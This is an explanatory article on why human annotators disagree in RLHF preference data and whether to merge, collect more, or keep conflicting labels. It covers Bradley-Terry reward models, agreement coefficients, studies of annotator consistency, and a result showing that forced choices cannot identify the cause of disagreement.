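# Annotator disagreement in preference data: when to merge labels, collect more, or keep the disagreement

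## How preference labels are made and what can be done when they conflict

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, first learns from a large amount of writing to predict the next piece of text. A model trained only this way makes a poor assistant, because it may respond to a question with whatever text would plausibly follow it on a web page. Developers therefore train the model further, partly on human opinion. Annotators, many of them paid, read two candidate answers to the same request and mark the better one, and the model learns to produce the kind of answers they prefer. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

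Annotators often disagree. Dataset builders can then merge the conflicting labels into one, collect more, or keep the disagreement in the data. The right choice depends on why the annotators disagreed, which is hard to tell from the labels alone.

### From preference pair to trained model

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025; current version November 2026) divides this training process into three steps. First, developers train the language model on example questions with good answers so that it learns to respond. Second, they collect preference pairs, each a prompt with two candidate responses. Annotators label the better response in each pair, and developers use these labels to train a reward model. This is usually a copy of the language model with an added final layer that converts a prompt and a response into a single number, the score. Third, the language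 model writes many responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. Some developers skip the separate reward model and adjust the language model directly on the pairs (direct preference optimization), but they need the same labels.

Preference labels matter most where no program can check the answer. The running example here, taken from Lambert, is a user who is panicking about a presentation they have to give tomorrow. Response A warmly tells the user that the stress is normal and suggests one quick practice run, then rest. Response B bluntly tells the user to practise, sleep and stop overthinking. Neither response is objectively correct.

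Many annotation interfaces offer more than two options. A five-point scale runs from "A much better" to "B much better", with a tie in the middle. Some early projects used an eight-point scale, which has no midpoint and so doesn't allow ties. Developers commonly reduce these answers to a binary signal before training, as Lambert notes, so "slightly better" and "much better" become the same label.

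Human labels are also expensive. Lambert estimates that in 2026 one human preference costs about a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, while a judgment by an AI model costs less than a cent. At these prices, collecting five labels on one pair uses money that could have bought one label on each of five pairs. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data is noisy but has little bias, while AI feedback is less noisy but more biased. Leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage.

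### Reading a score as a probability

The reward model needs a rule that connects its scores to people's choices. Most developers use the Bradley-Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two responses. If the warm response (A) scores 2 and the blunt one (B) scores 1, the difference is 1, and the formula gives 1/(1 + 0.37) = 0.73. The reward model predicts that A will win 73 out of 100 judgments. Scores of 102 and 101 also give 0.73, because the formula uses only the difference. Equal scores give 0.5, and a difference of 3 gives 0.95.

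Training adjusts the scores to make the observed labels as probable as possible. The loss for each label is the negative logarithm of the probability the reward model gave to the response the annotator chose. If the model gave A a probability of 0.73, the loss is 0.31 for a label favoring A and 1.31 for a label favoring B.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, treats the formula as a local approximation and does not claim that human values lie on one scale. It interprets a larger gap in scores as a more reliable preference. But a probability of 0.73 could mean, for example, that each person chooses A 73 times out of 100, or that 73 people out of 100 choose A every time. The model gives both populations the same scores.

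### Three against two

Now let five annotators judge the pair. Three choose the warm response and two choose the blunt one.

Splits like this are common. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the labelers for InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose training method became the standard for RLHF, agreed with each other 72.6 percent of the time. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) reports significant disagreement even between labelers who understood the task in a similar way and were trying to be consistent, so carelessness can't be the whole explanation. The five answers could have come from at least three quite different situations.

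Perhaps everyone leans slightly towards the warm response but answers unreliably, so that each annotator has a 60 percent chance of picking A. People do waver this much. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same response as before in only 68 percent of them. (The scale included "about the same", so some of the other answers may have changed to a tie rather than to the opposite response.) If unreliability explains the split, the two votes for B are not evidence of a different taste, and it makes sense to merge the labels. However, a majority of five annotators would favor A only 68 times in 100, so a developer who cares about this pair might collect more labels before merging.

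Some evidence suggests that merging labels helps. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), taking the most common answer of three labelers raised agreement with the researchers from 72 to 77 percent. This could be because part of the disagreement was noise, or because most labelers shared the researchers' taste and the vote discarded the other labelers' answers.

Annotators may also disagree because the population is stably divided. Suppose 60 percent of people want comfort when they panic, 40 percent want to be told to get on with it, and everyone would give the same answer next week. Merging these labels would train the model to serve the larger group and ignore the smaller one. Collecting more labels would give a better estimate of each group's size, but the disagreement would remain. The case for keeping the disagreement is strongest here, for example so that a model can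 learn to give different users different answers.

In the remaining situation, most annotators have no preference. One in five prefers A, and the other four click at random because the interface has no tie button. Half of those random clicks land on A, which again brings its share to 20 + 40 = 60 percent. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) calls such answers non-attitudes, meaning answers that people give to satisfy the demands of the task, and recommends excluding them or giving them less weight. To find them, the developer has to collect new labels for the same question, with "no difference" as a permitted answer. Another hundred forced choices would only estimate the 60 percent more precisely. Adding such an option can leave most labels intact. *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* (2026) describes a dataset whose annotators could mark a text as very unclear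 instead of labelling its emotion, and they did so in 3,411 of 211,225 rows.

If each of five randomly chosen annotators answers once, all three situations produce a 3–2 split for A with the same probability, about 35 percent. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) proved a general version of this in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*. Anonymous forced choices show which way a population leans and by how much, but an even split fits pure noise, a permanent division and universal indifference equally well. These call for different responses (in the paper's terms, to denoise, to personalize, and to query further or abstain), and no procedure using only such data can reliably pick the right one. Saravanan and colleagues add that a persistent disagreement need not deserve respect. Real pairs are also likely to mix the three, with some annotators divided, some wavering and some indifferent.

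### The forms a label can take

"Keeping the disagreement" can mean several things, depending on how much of the annotation record is kept. Suppose annotators 1, 2 and 3, who are under thirty, chose the warm response, while annotators 4 and 5, who are older, chose the blunt one.

| Form | What the dataset holds for this pair |
|---|---|
| Majority label | A |
| Soft label | A 0.6, B 0.4 |
| One label per group | under thirty: A; thirty and over: B |
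| Annotator-level labels | 1: A, 2: A, 3: A, 4: B, 5: B |

A majority label is the answer that got the most votes. A soft label is the share of annotators who gave each answer, which the reward model is trained to predict. Labels per group store one answer for each kind of annotator, and annotator-level labels record each annotator's answer separately. The last three are pluralistic labels, which keep more than one answer as legitimate. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of more than 120 works on annotator disagreement, sorts existing methods by whether they predict a consensus, a distribution, a group's answer, or an individual's answer. These four targets match the four forms of label.

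The choice of label changes what the reward model learns. With the majority label, the penalty for this pair keeps shrinking as the score of A rises above the score of B, so training on the pair always favors more certainty. With the soft label, the penalty is smallest when the predicted probability that A is preferred is 0.6, which corresponds to a score difference of 0.41. If the difference is larger, training on the pair reduces it. In practice, training on other pairs and passing over the data only once both limit the effect of the choice.

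The soft label is still 0.6 in all three situations. Group labels seem more informative, but the groups have only three and two annotators, so a 3–2 split would match them perfectly one time in ten even if age had nothing to do with the answers.

A developer who keeps each annotator's labels can compute every other form from them later, but can't recover them once only a merged form remains. The emotion study found that annotators differed both in how readily they applied several labels at once and in which neighbouring emotions they told apart. These patterns can't be detected without annotator identifiers. Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych (2023), in *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild*, advise dataset builders to publish the raw annotations along with the merged ones. In their count of published text datasets where several labels needed reconciling, 34 percent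 of papers reported a majority vote and 1 percent a statistical model of the annotators, while the method was unknown for 46 percent.

### What an agreement coefficient measures

Before choosing, most developers look at a summary figure. The simplest is the share of items on which two annotators agree, but two people who click at random on a two-way choice will agree half the time. An agreement coefficient corrects for this. The best known, Cohen's kappa, is

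κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement that chance alone would give.

We can illustrate kappa by treating the InstructGPT figure of 72.6 percent as the agreement between two typical labelers on two-way choices. If each picks the left-hand response half the time, they would both pick left by chance on 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 of the pairs and both pick right on another 0.25, so chance agreement, p_e, is 0.5. Then κ = (0.726 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.45, which means their agreement is 45 percent of the way from chance to perfect. If both instead picked the left-hand response 80 percent of the time, chance agreement would be 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68, and the same 72.6 percent would give a kappa of only 0.14.

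Krippendorff's alpha applies the same principle and equals one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It can handle missing answers and any number of annotators, which suits preference data, where each annotator usually sees only some of the pairs. Published scales for interpreting these coefficients conflict. One calls a kappa between 0.41 and 0.60 "moderate" agreement, while Krippendorff treated an alpha below 0.667 as a sign of unreliable labels. Klie and colleagues call such boundaries arbitrary and without theoretical foundation.

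Kappa cannot show why annotators disagree, and a better threshold would not change that. In a dataset of pairs like the running example, half might lean 60–40 to the left-hand response and half to the right-hand one. Two annotators drawn at random would then agree on a pair with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. Chance agreement is 0.5, so kappa is 0.04. It has this value whether everyone wavers, the population is stably divided, or most annotators are guessing because they see no difference. A manager who took it as proof of bad work might dismiss people who, in the divided population, answer with perfect consistency. Xu and Jurgens likewise object that kappa and alpha "conflate ambiguity with unreliability".

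Some of the lost information can be recovered by computing agreement separately for every two annotators. If the same people form the same camps across many comparisons, agreement will be very high within a camp and very low across camps, a pattern that a single average hides. This calculation requires a record of which annotator gave each label, and enough comparisons that the same two people both judged.

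### From error to information

Dawid and Skene (1979) gave the older view of disagreement its classic statistical form. Their model assumes that each item has one hidden true label and estimates how often each annotator departs from it, so disagreement is error by definition. Aroyo and Welty (2015), in *Truth Is a Lie*, challenged this assumption with sentences from medical texts. Annotators all agreed that a sentence naming antibiotics as the first treatment for typhus expressed a "treats" relation. They split over a sentence that only implied this relation, by describing the use of DDT against typhus-carrying insects when antibiotics were in short supply. The disagreement reflected vagueness in the text, and the paper concluded that it "is not noise but signal". Aroyo and Welty also argued that stricter guidelines raise agreement scores partly by forcing people into choices they may not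 believe in. Such criticism led to perspectivism, a research programme that *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) defines as treating variation among annotators as meaningful information. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers, goes further and calls on the field to reclaim disagreement as a "high-fidelity signal".

That is too strong as a general rule, at least for preference data, because people in the memory study who were asked twice failed to repeat their choice about a third of the time. Each tradition is right about some causes of a 3–2 split but tends to assume they explain every split. Lambert still lists whether to treat disagreement as noise or signal among the open questions of RLHF. Fleisig and colleagues, who favour the perspectivist side, concede that its methods will see limited use until someone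 can filter out spam and inattention without also filtering out minority opinion.

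## Why annotators disagree, and whether they would give the same answer again

Two papers at ICML, a machine learning conference, drew nearly opposite lessons from human feedback data. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) concluded that most disagreement between annotators comes from differences in taste, which merging the labels would erase. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argued that many answers express no preference, so keeping the disagreement may preserve noise. The first paper only compared annotators with one another, while the second only compared annotators with themselves.

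### Causes visible in the pairs

Zhang and colleagues obtained the individual answers behind two preference datasets whose creators had published only merged labels. In MultiPref, four annotators judged each of about 10,000 pairs. They chose the better response or called a tie, and said whether the winner was slightly or significantly better. In HelpSteer2, which has about 12,000 pairs, three to five annotators scored each response separately for helpfulness, from 1 to 5. Zhang and colleagues inferred preferences from these scores, treating a gap of one point as a slight preference and a gap of two or more as a significant one. They also restored the pairs with the most disagreement, which the public version of HelpSteer2 had left out.

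One study of MultiPref and HelpSteer2 called a pair of responses "diverging" if its annotators disagreed about which was better and at least one had more than a slight preference. Three votes for "A slightly better" and one for "B significantly better" therefore count, as does an even split between strong opinions. By this definition, 39 percent of pairs in MultiPref and 24 percent in HelpSteer2 diverged. In 11 percent of MultiPref pairs and 15 percent of HelpSteer2 pairs, some annotators significantly preferred A and others significantly preferred B. Agreement, measured by a Cohen's kappa weighted to penalize large differences more than small ones, was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2.

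The researchers read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and listed ten causes of disagreement. Three of the researchers then coded 50 new pairs from each dataset and agreed fairly well (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.68 for MultiPref and 0.62 for HelpSteer2). A pair can have several causes, so each column below adds up to about 160 percent.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
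| Unclear prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal for safety reasons | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |
| One response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Both refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

Differences in response length were the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets. One MultiPref user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. One response discussed the considerations in 356 words, and the other said in 53 words that it depends on the person. An example of an unclear prompt is "Pretend you are a postgresql server" (PostgreSQL is a database program). One response was an introduction in character, and the other displayed a command prompt and waited for input. Both are reasonable readings of the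 request. The refusal rows differ sharply between the datasets, probably because MultiPref includes prompts from a collection on harmful requests.

Zhang and colleagues concluded that factors such as length, complexity or an unclear prompt influence more than 75 percent of disagreements, and that most disagreement reflects "individual predilections" rather than annotator error. They then built reward models that predict both the winning response and disagreement among annotators.

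The claim about annotator error doesn't follow from the coding. The last row of the table covers mistakes in the responses, such as invented facts, which annotators may overlook or weigh differently. No row covers annotators who skimmed the text or clicked the wrong button, and the coders could hardly have identified these cases, because such errors leave no trace in the prompt or the responses. Most pairs of responses also differ somewhat in length or layout, so a coder who looks for a reason for disagreement will usually find one. Coding pairs on which everyone agreed would help test whether these differences matter. If length differs just as visibly in those pairs, the length differences found in 38 percent of the disputed pairs explain little.

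The rate of divergence doesn't rule out noise either. Suppose all annotators prefer the same response in every pair, but each picks the other one by accident 12 percent of the time. Four annotators would then all agree on 60 percent of the pairs (0.88⁴) and split on the other 40 percent. That is close to MultiPref's 39 percent, although the comparison is loose because it ignores ties and the strength of preferences. These annotators would repeat their own answers 79 percent of the time, more often than the 68 percent for real people in the memory study.

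For most of the disputed pairs the researchers coded, a sensible person could defend either choice. This is evidence that disagreements don't usually come from some annotators missing an obviously better response. The coding doesn't show whether the annotators chose for the reasons the researchers saw.

### Asking annotators for their reasons

Research on another task suggests that outsiders are poor at guessing these reasons. In natural language inference, annotators read two sentences and decide whether the second is true, false or undetermined given the first. Linguists had studied disputed items and assigned causes to the disagreement. In *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI*, Jiang, Tan and de Marneffe (2023) had 48 people label 122 items and explain their answers, with at least ten explanations per item. One of the researchers then coded the causes again from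 these explanations, and the new codes agreed only weakly with the linguists' codes (alpha of 0.30).

Annotators often disagreed because they were answering different questions about the same sentence, a cause the linguists had missed. This happened in 28 of the 122 items. In one sentence, a commentator had a very large following among pundits because of his stance on air strikes. Some annotators judged whether the following was large, and others judged whether his stance was the reason for it. The explanations also showed that in 16 cases people gave the same label for quite different reasons.

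Some of the difference between the two codings may come from the coders rather than the evidence they used, and a difference in length is easier to spot than an ambiguous sentence. An alpha of 0.68 among Zhang and colleagues' coders only means that three people who share a list of causes apply it similarly, and the annotators themselves might have given other reasons for disagreeing.

Explanations can also expose mistakes. Jiang and colleagues found that only six of 1,415 explanations revealed a misreading, which supports the view that carelessness is a minor cause of disagreement when a study recruits its annotators well. *VariErr NLI* (2024), however, found that errors were often hidden among legitimate variation. Four annotators labeled 500 inference items and gave a reason for each label, then judged in a second round whether each reason, including their own, supported its label. An annotator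 who no longer accepts their own reason has probably made an error, whereas one who stands by it against the others has a different reading.

### Answers with no preference behind them

Ghafouri and colleagues start from sixty years of research on surveys. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that many people gave close to random answers when interviewers asked them the same political question again months later. They had no opinion but answered anyway, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. These answers are the non-attitudes from the running example. Adding "I don't know" as an option can greatly change the distribution of answers.

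Other people have some basis for a judgment but form it only when asked. Psychologists call this a constructed preference. It depends on whatever stands out then, so people may choose A over B but give B the higher score when they rate the two separately. They also make different decisions about the same treatment depending on whether they are told that its survival rate is 90 percent or that its mortality rate is 10 percent.

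Ghafouri and colleagues sort annotators' answers into four types and propose a treatment for each.

| Type | What lies behind the answer | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No preference; the annotator answers because the task demands it | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | A judgment put together on the spot, which may change with the context | Improve the way of asking; interpret with caution |
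| Measurement artifact | A failure of the process, such as a response the annotator didn't read | Repair the task or screen the annotators |
| Genuine preference | A real attitude, though perhaps not a settled one | Train on it, and use pluralistic methods |

They argue that these types would still be necessary with a more elaborate noise model, because they call for different treatments. Someone who chooses A over B in 75 percent of contexts has a weak preference, which a reward model can reasonably learn. If someone has no preference, there is nothing to learn, however accurate the noise model is.

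Ghafouri and colleagues propose four tests to tell the types apart, all based on the idea that a real preference should stay the same when something irrelevant changes. Temporal consistency means giving the same answer to the same item later, and a failure suggests a non-attitude. Framing consistency means giving the same answer when the item is reworded without changing its meaning, and a failure suggests a constructed preference. Order consistency means choosing the same response after the two responses swap positions, and testing it catches people who do the minimum and favor one side of the screen. Cross-item consistency means taking a coherent position across items that involve the same value.

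They expect people to have stable preferences, and so to pass such tests, when one response is clearly better. They worry mainly about abstract or value-laden judgments.

### How much inconsistency the scores contain

In most preference datasets, no annotator sees the same item twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues used two that contain repeated or similar items. In PRISM, people converse with language models and score the replies on a scale up to 100. In PluriHarms, 100 annotators rate how harmful requests to an AI system are, from 0 to 100. The researchers compared each annotator's ratings of similar prompts and counted a pair of ratings as inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points. They found that 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9 percent) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7 percent) were inconsistent.

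Both rates include sensible judgments. PRISM's annotators score responses, but the search for similar items compared prompts. The responses were also identical in only 65 of the 136 inconsistent cases. In the other 71, the annotator gave different scores to two different responses, as the task requires. The rate also depends heavily on which pairs of ratings are counted, and it was 55 percent in a wider pool of nearly 44,000.

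The PluriHarms figure comes from only seven pairs of prompts. The researchers expected the two prompts in four of these pairs to get different scores. They thought, for example, that a request for a graphic account of children abusing a cat over several days should count as more harmful than a request for a milder account. Judging by the paper's tables, about 106 of the 240 "inconsistencies" come from annotators whose scores differed in the way the researchers expected.

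The three remaining pairs are a better test because the researchers considered their wordings equivalent. Across these pairs, 16.7 percent of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. The share was 5 percent for two harmless questions about the education of Goldman Sachs executives, but 24 percent for two requests for help overriding the safety systems of a nuclear reactor. One annotator rated one reactor request 100 and the other 0. This is good evidence that wording affects harm ratings, though a single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent. The annotators as a group rated one of the reactor requests 15 points higher, so perhaps it does sound more dangerous.

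In their strictest test, Ghafouri and colleagues examined the 44 PRISM cases in which a person rated the same response from the same model to the same prompt more than once and gave scores at least 15 points apart. They judged 25 of these (57 percent) to be non-attitudes, 14 constructed preferences, 4 measurement artifacts and 1 a genuine but unsettled preference. One annotator scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, which a reader could find either balanced or evasive. In another case, an annotator gave scores of 47 and 1 to a response that only repeated the user's prompt.

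The 57 percent is a share of the cases in which somebody was inconsistent, not the share of feedback that means nothing. The sample excluded anyone who gave the same score twice, and the paper doesn't report how many people did, so we can't use the 44 cases to estimate how often annotators give the same score again.

The classification is also partly circular, because the researchers decided what counted as a non-attitude largely by asking whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content. They classified all 18 cases with greetings and similar small talk as non-attitudes, and none of the cases with value-laden content. Small talk is probably so common in the sample because it recurs word for word. Only 4 of the 44 cases were value-laden, so this analysis provides little evidence about the judgments that worry Ghafouri and colleagues most.

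### What happens when inconsistent annotators are left out

According to the paper, removing highly inconsistent annotators from PluriHarms flips the majority label, harmful or not harmful, for 18.6 percent of prompts. "Inconsistent" has yet another meaning here. The researchers sorted the prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and divided the variation in each annotator's ratings within a theme by the variation expected in a random selection of that annotator's ratings. A ratio near 1 means that the person's ratings vary as much within a theme as they do in general.

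Such scatter isn't necessarily a fault, because prompts on one theme can differ greatly in severity. An annotator who rates the graphic cruelty request above the milder one, as the researchers themselves expected, is scored as less consistent than one who gives every request about cruelty a 95. The less consistent annotators also gave lower harm ratings (a correlation of −0.65). Ghafouri and colleagues interpret this as a bias of unstable annotators towards permissiveness, but it could partly reflect that people who draw distinctions within a theme will rate some of its prompts low.

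The 18.6 percent figure is hard to reconcile with the detailed results. The researchers repeatedly drew five annotators at random and took their majority label. Compared with drawing from all annotators, the label changed for 17 prompts when they drew only from the more consistent half, and for 11 when they drew only from the less consistent half. The 18.6 percent probably combines the two, since 28 prompts would be 18.6 percent of about 150. In that case, removing the less consistent half changes about 11 percent of the labels. Removing a random half would be a useful comparison, because prompts with an average rating near the cutoff of 50 can change label after almost any change in the pool.

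The paper also reports a 13-point gap in mean harm ratings between the two halves. Leaving out the less consistent half would raise the overall mean by only about half that much. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether any such filtering makes a better reward model.

### The same people, asked twice

Repeated scores on a 100-point scale make annotators' preferences between responses look less stable than they are. Someone in a generous mood may score both responses 30 points higher than last week and still prefer the same one. To measure how stable preferences are, researchers have to ask annotators to compare the same pairs again.

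*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, the source of the 68 percent, did this on a small scale. Participants compared answers to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT, and the researchers had picked pairs that differed substantially, so participants had good reason to have a preference. They chose the same response again 74 percent of the time (34 of 46) when they had first called it "much better", and 59 percent of the time (17 of 29) when they had called it "slightly better". The difference is plausible, but it could be due to chance in so small a sample. The researchers dropped the slight preferences before training their model.

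If strong preferences are more stable, the disagreements most likely to persist in Zhang and colleagues' data are those on the 11 and 15 percent of pairs with strong opinions on both sides. But about a quarter of strong opinions in the memory study did not recur, so some of these disagreements are probably noise too.

A retest is most informative when compared with agreement between different people. There is no sign of stable differences between annotators if they match their own earlier answers no better than they match other people's, and all their disagreement is persistent if they always repeat their answers. The few studies that report both measures, none of them on preferences, suggest that the result often falls between these extremes. For *Ambiguous Images With Human Judgments for Robust Visual Event Classification* (2022), six people judged some of the same unclear images again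 after five months. Their scores correlated at 0.79 with their own earlier scores, compared with 0.67 between different people. Participants in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) rated how similar two responses were. Their ratings were highly stable when the same pair came back in reverse order, but agreement between participants was low, with an alpha of 0.33 for similarity of meaning and 0.61 for similarity of form.

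Ghafouri and colleagues found no sign that the noise in PluriHarms came from a few annotators whom a developer could dismiss. Demographic, political and psychological traits barely predicted an annotator's inconsistency, which varied more between themes than between people. *Who and What?* (2026) likewise attributes much of the variation in labels to individual reactions to particular items, and less to the characteristics of annotators or to the items alone.

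Ghafouri and colleagues recommend that developers routinely repeat 5 to 8 percent of items, with at least 20 other items before each repeat, and estimate that this adds 5 to 10 percent to the cost. They suggest 15 to 20 repeats per annotator. Repeating 5 to 8 percent would give 11 to 18 repeats for each of MultiPref's annotators, who judged about 225 pairs each, but only 4 to 6 for each of HelpSteer2's, who judged about 75. Even with 20 repeats, a measured consistency of 70 percent for one annotator has a margin of error of about 20 points either way. Repeats can therefore show how reliable a whole pool of annotators is, but they are a poor basis for judging individuals.

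### Consistent answers to different questions

Ghafouri and colleagues point out that passing every test doesn't make an annotator's label valid, because people may understand the instructions differently. One annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third something the user can act on.

An annotator who reads "helpful" as "supportive" chooses the warm response to the user who panics about tomorrow's presentation. The annotator makes the same choice a week later, or if the user's message is reworded or the responses are reordered, and favors warm responses to other anxious users too. A colleague who reads "helpful" as "gives clear instructions" chooses the blunt response just as reliably. All four tests compare a person's choices with that same person's other choices, so they can detect a change in one person's interpretation but not a difference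 between two people's interpretations.

Two annotators who understand "helpful" differently will keep disagreeing, and in the data this looks just like a difference in values. Yet they might agree completely if the instructions defined the word. Personalizing the model for each of them would preserve their misunderstanding. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest interviewing annotators about how they understand the criteria, or testing statistically whether particular items work differently in different groups. They recommend concrete instructions with examples, and separate questions about, say, accuracy and completeness instead of a single question about quality.

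This also complicates Zhang and colleagues' findings. An annotator may choose the 53-word answer about necklaces because they like short answers, or because they believe the instructions reward concision. A model could learn to serve that taste, but the belief might disappear if the task were defined more clearly. Checking for consistency also won't catch a shortcut, because someone who always picks the longer response without reading either would pass a retest, a rewording and a swap of positions.

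### Other formats and other annotators

Disagreement also depends on the labeling format. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had 33 computer science students label 720 preference pairs in two formats. In one, the students rated single responses from 1 to 5, as HelpSteer2's annotators did. In the other, they saw both responses, chose the better one or neither, and said how much better it was, much as in MultiPref. Each pair went to two students, who labeled it in both formats. The instructions deliberately left "quality" undefined.

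Agreement on which response was better was about the same in both formats, with a kappa of 0.38 for the ratings and 0.40 for the direct choices. But the students disagreed about largely different items in each format. Dsouza and Kovatchev called an item ambiguous if the two students' scores differed by at least three points, and the sets of ambiguous items from the two formats overlapped by only 0.25, where 1 would mean identical sets. The size of the disagreement on an item in one format correlated at just 0.2 with its size in the other.

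Individual students changed their answers too. The choice implied by a student's ratings matched that student's direct choice only 60 percent of the time, barely more often than two different students' direct choices matched each other (59 percent). Many of the mismatches between formats involved a tie in one and a preference in the other. Reversals were rarer, at 12 percent between a student's ratings and direct choices and 19 percent between two students' direct choices.

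Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that disagreement depends more on the design of the task than on the items. Their data can't quite support this, because no student did the same format twice. If people repeat a choice only about two thirds of the time when nothing has changed, much of the 40 percent mismatch could be response noise. With two labels per item, the list of ambiguous items would also change considerably if two other students did the same task. The study does show that an item's disagreement in one format only weakly predicts its disagreement in another. A developer who sets aside "controversial" pairs based on two labels may be choosing them largely by chance.

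A new group of annotators can also disagree on items where the first group agreed. Jiang and colleagues included 12 items on which all five original annotators had given the same answer, intending to use them for quality control. The new annotators split on these too, and gave legitimate explanations for their different answers. This may be partly because the new format allowed several labels per person, but five annotators can also miss a minority view by chance. If a fifth of the population would give a different answer, a random group of five will include none of those people about one time in three (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

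The new annotators chose a single label in 83 percent of their responses, although they could have chosen more, according to *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanation* (2023), which analyzed the same annotations. This fits people disagreeing with each other better than it fits everyone being unsure, but someone can feel sure of one answer today and of another next week.

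The difference between MultiPref's 39 percent and HelpSteer2's 24 percent is hard to interpret because the datasets differ in their prompts, formats, annotators and number of labels per pair, and any of these could account for it. For the same reason, a developer can't use a consistency rate from someone else's study, and has to measure its own by repeating items in its own format with its own annotators.

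## What labels can reveal about the kind of disagreement

Saravanan, Salla and Kota proved that forced choices cannot show why annotators disagree. They also worked out that finding the reason requires having some annotators judge the same preference pair twice and giving annotators a way to decline to choose. Both are easy to add to an annotation interface, but collecting enough of these answers to explain the disagreement on a single pair is very expensive.

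### Three numbers behind a split

Saravanan and colleagues assume that each annotator has a stable outlook, which includes their tastes, values and understanding of the task. On any occasion, the annotator prefers A, prefers B, or has a non-binary response, such as a tie or an abstention. The answer can change between occasions, but the chance of each answer stays the same.

We can call the chance of preferring A minus the chance of preferring B the annotator's lean. It is 1 for someone who always prefers A, −1 for someone who always prefers B, and 0.2 for someone who picks A 60 percent of the time and B 40 percent. Three numbers then describe a pair:

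- μ (mu), the average preference, is the mean lean across annotators.
- τ (tau), the persistent disagreement, is the variance of the lean across annotators.
- α (alpha), the non-binary mass, is the share of responses that are non-binary. It has nothing to do with Krippendorff's alpha.

If every annotator has a lean of 0.2, the labels vary a great deal, but τ is zero because the annotators don't differ from one another.

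When the interface forces a choice, the model assumes that an annotator without a preference tosses a fair coin. The three situations that could produce the 3–2 split over the warm and the blunt response then look like this:

| Situation | μ | τ | α |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone picks A 60 percent of the time | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 60 percent always pick A, 40 percent always pick B | 0.2 | 0.96 | 0 |
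| One in five always picks A, the rest have no preference | 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.8 |

### What forced choices leave open

Statisticians call a quantity identified if unlimited data of a given kind would determine it. With one anonymous forced choice per annotator, the share of labels for A is (1 + μ)/2, which is 60 percent in all three rows. The data therefore identify μ but not τ or α, because neither appears in the formula.

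Saravanan and colleagues proved exactly which values remain possible:

α ≤ 1 − |μ| and τ ≤ 1 − α − μ²

The limits exist because an annotator who often has no preference can't also have a strong lean. Every combination within the limits is possible. For a 60–40 split, α can be anything from 0 to 0.8, and τ can be anything from 0 to 0.96. For a 50–50 split, α and τ can each be anything from 0 to 1. Pure noise (τ = 0, α = 0), a permanent division (τ = 1, α = 0) and universal indifference (τ = 0, α = 1) are all consistent with that split.

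The more lopsided the split, the less persistent disagreement there can be. If 95 percent of a large sample choose A, μ is 0.9, so α is at most 0.1 and τ at most 0.19. Forced choices can therefore show that a pair has little persistent disagreement, but not that it has a lot.

Collecting more labels doesn't help a statistical test determine whether a 50–50 split comes from noise or from a permanent division. The labels follow the same distribution in both cases, so the test must return "division" equally often in both. If it does so 30 percent of the time, it is wrong in 30 percent of the noisy cases and 70 percent of the divided ones. The two error rates always add up to 100 percent, regardless of the number of labels.

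### Asking the same annotators twice

Repeated answers identify τ. If a choice of A counts as +1 and a choice of B as −1, the product of two answers is +1 when they match and −1 when they don't, so the average product is one minus twice the rate of disagreement.

Two different annotators answer independently, and the average answer is μ, so the average product is μ². When one annotator with lean m answers twice, the average product is m². Across all annotators, the mean of m² is μ² + τ, because the mean of a square is the square of the mean plus the variance. This gives

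disagreement between annotators = (1 − μ²)/2

disagreement of annotators with themselves = (1 − μ² − τ)/2

and, subtracting the second from the first,

τ = 2 × (disagreement between annotators − disagreement of annotators with themselves)

If two annotators disagree about a pair 40 percent of the time, and annotators who see it again contradict themselves 15 percent of the time, then τ = 2 × (0.40 − 0.15) = 0.5. A 40 percent disagreement rate means that about 72 percent of people choose one response and 28 percent choose the other. With that split, τ could be at most 0.8. Since 0.5 is five eighths of 0.8, five eighths of the disagreement is persistent and the rest is response noise.

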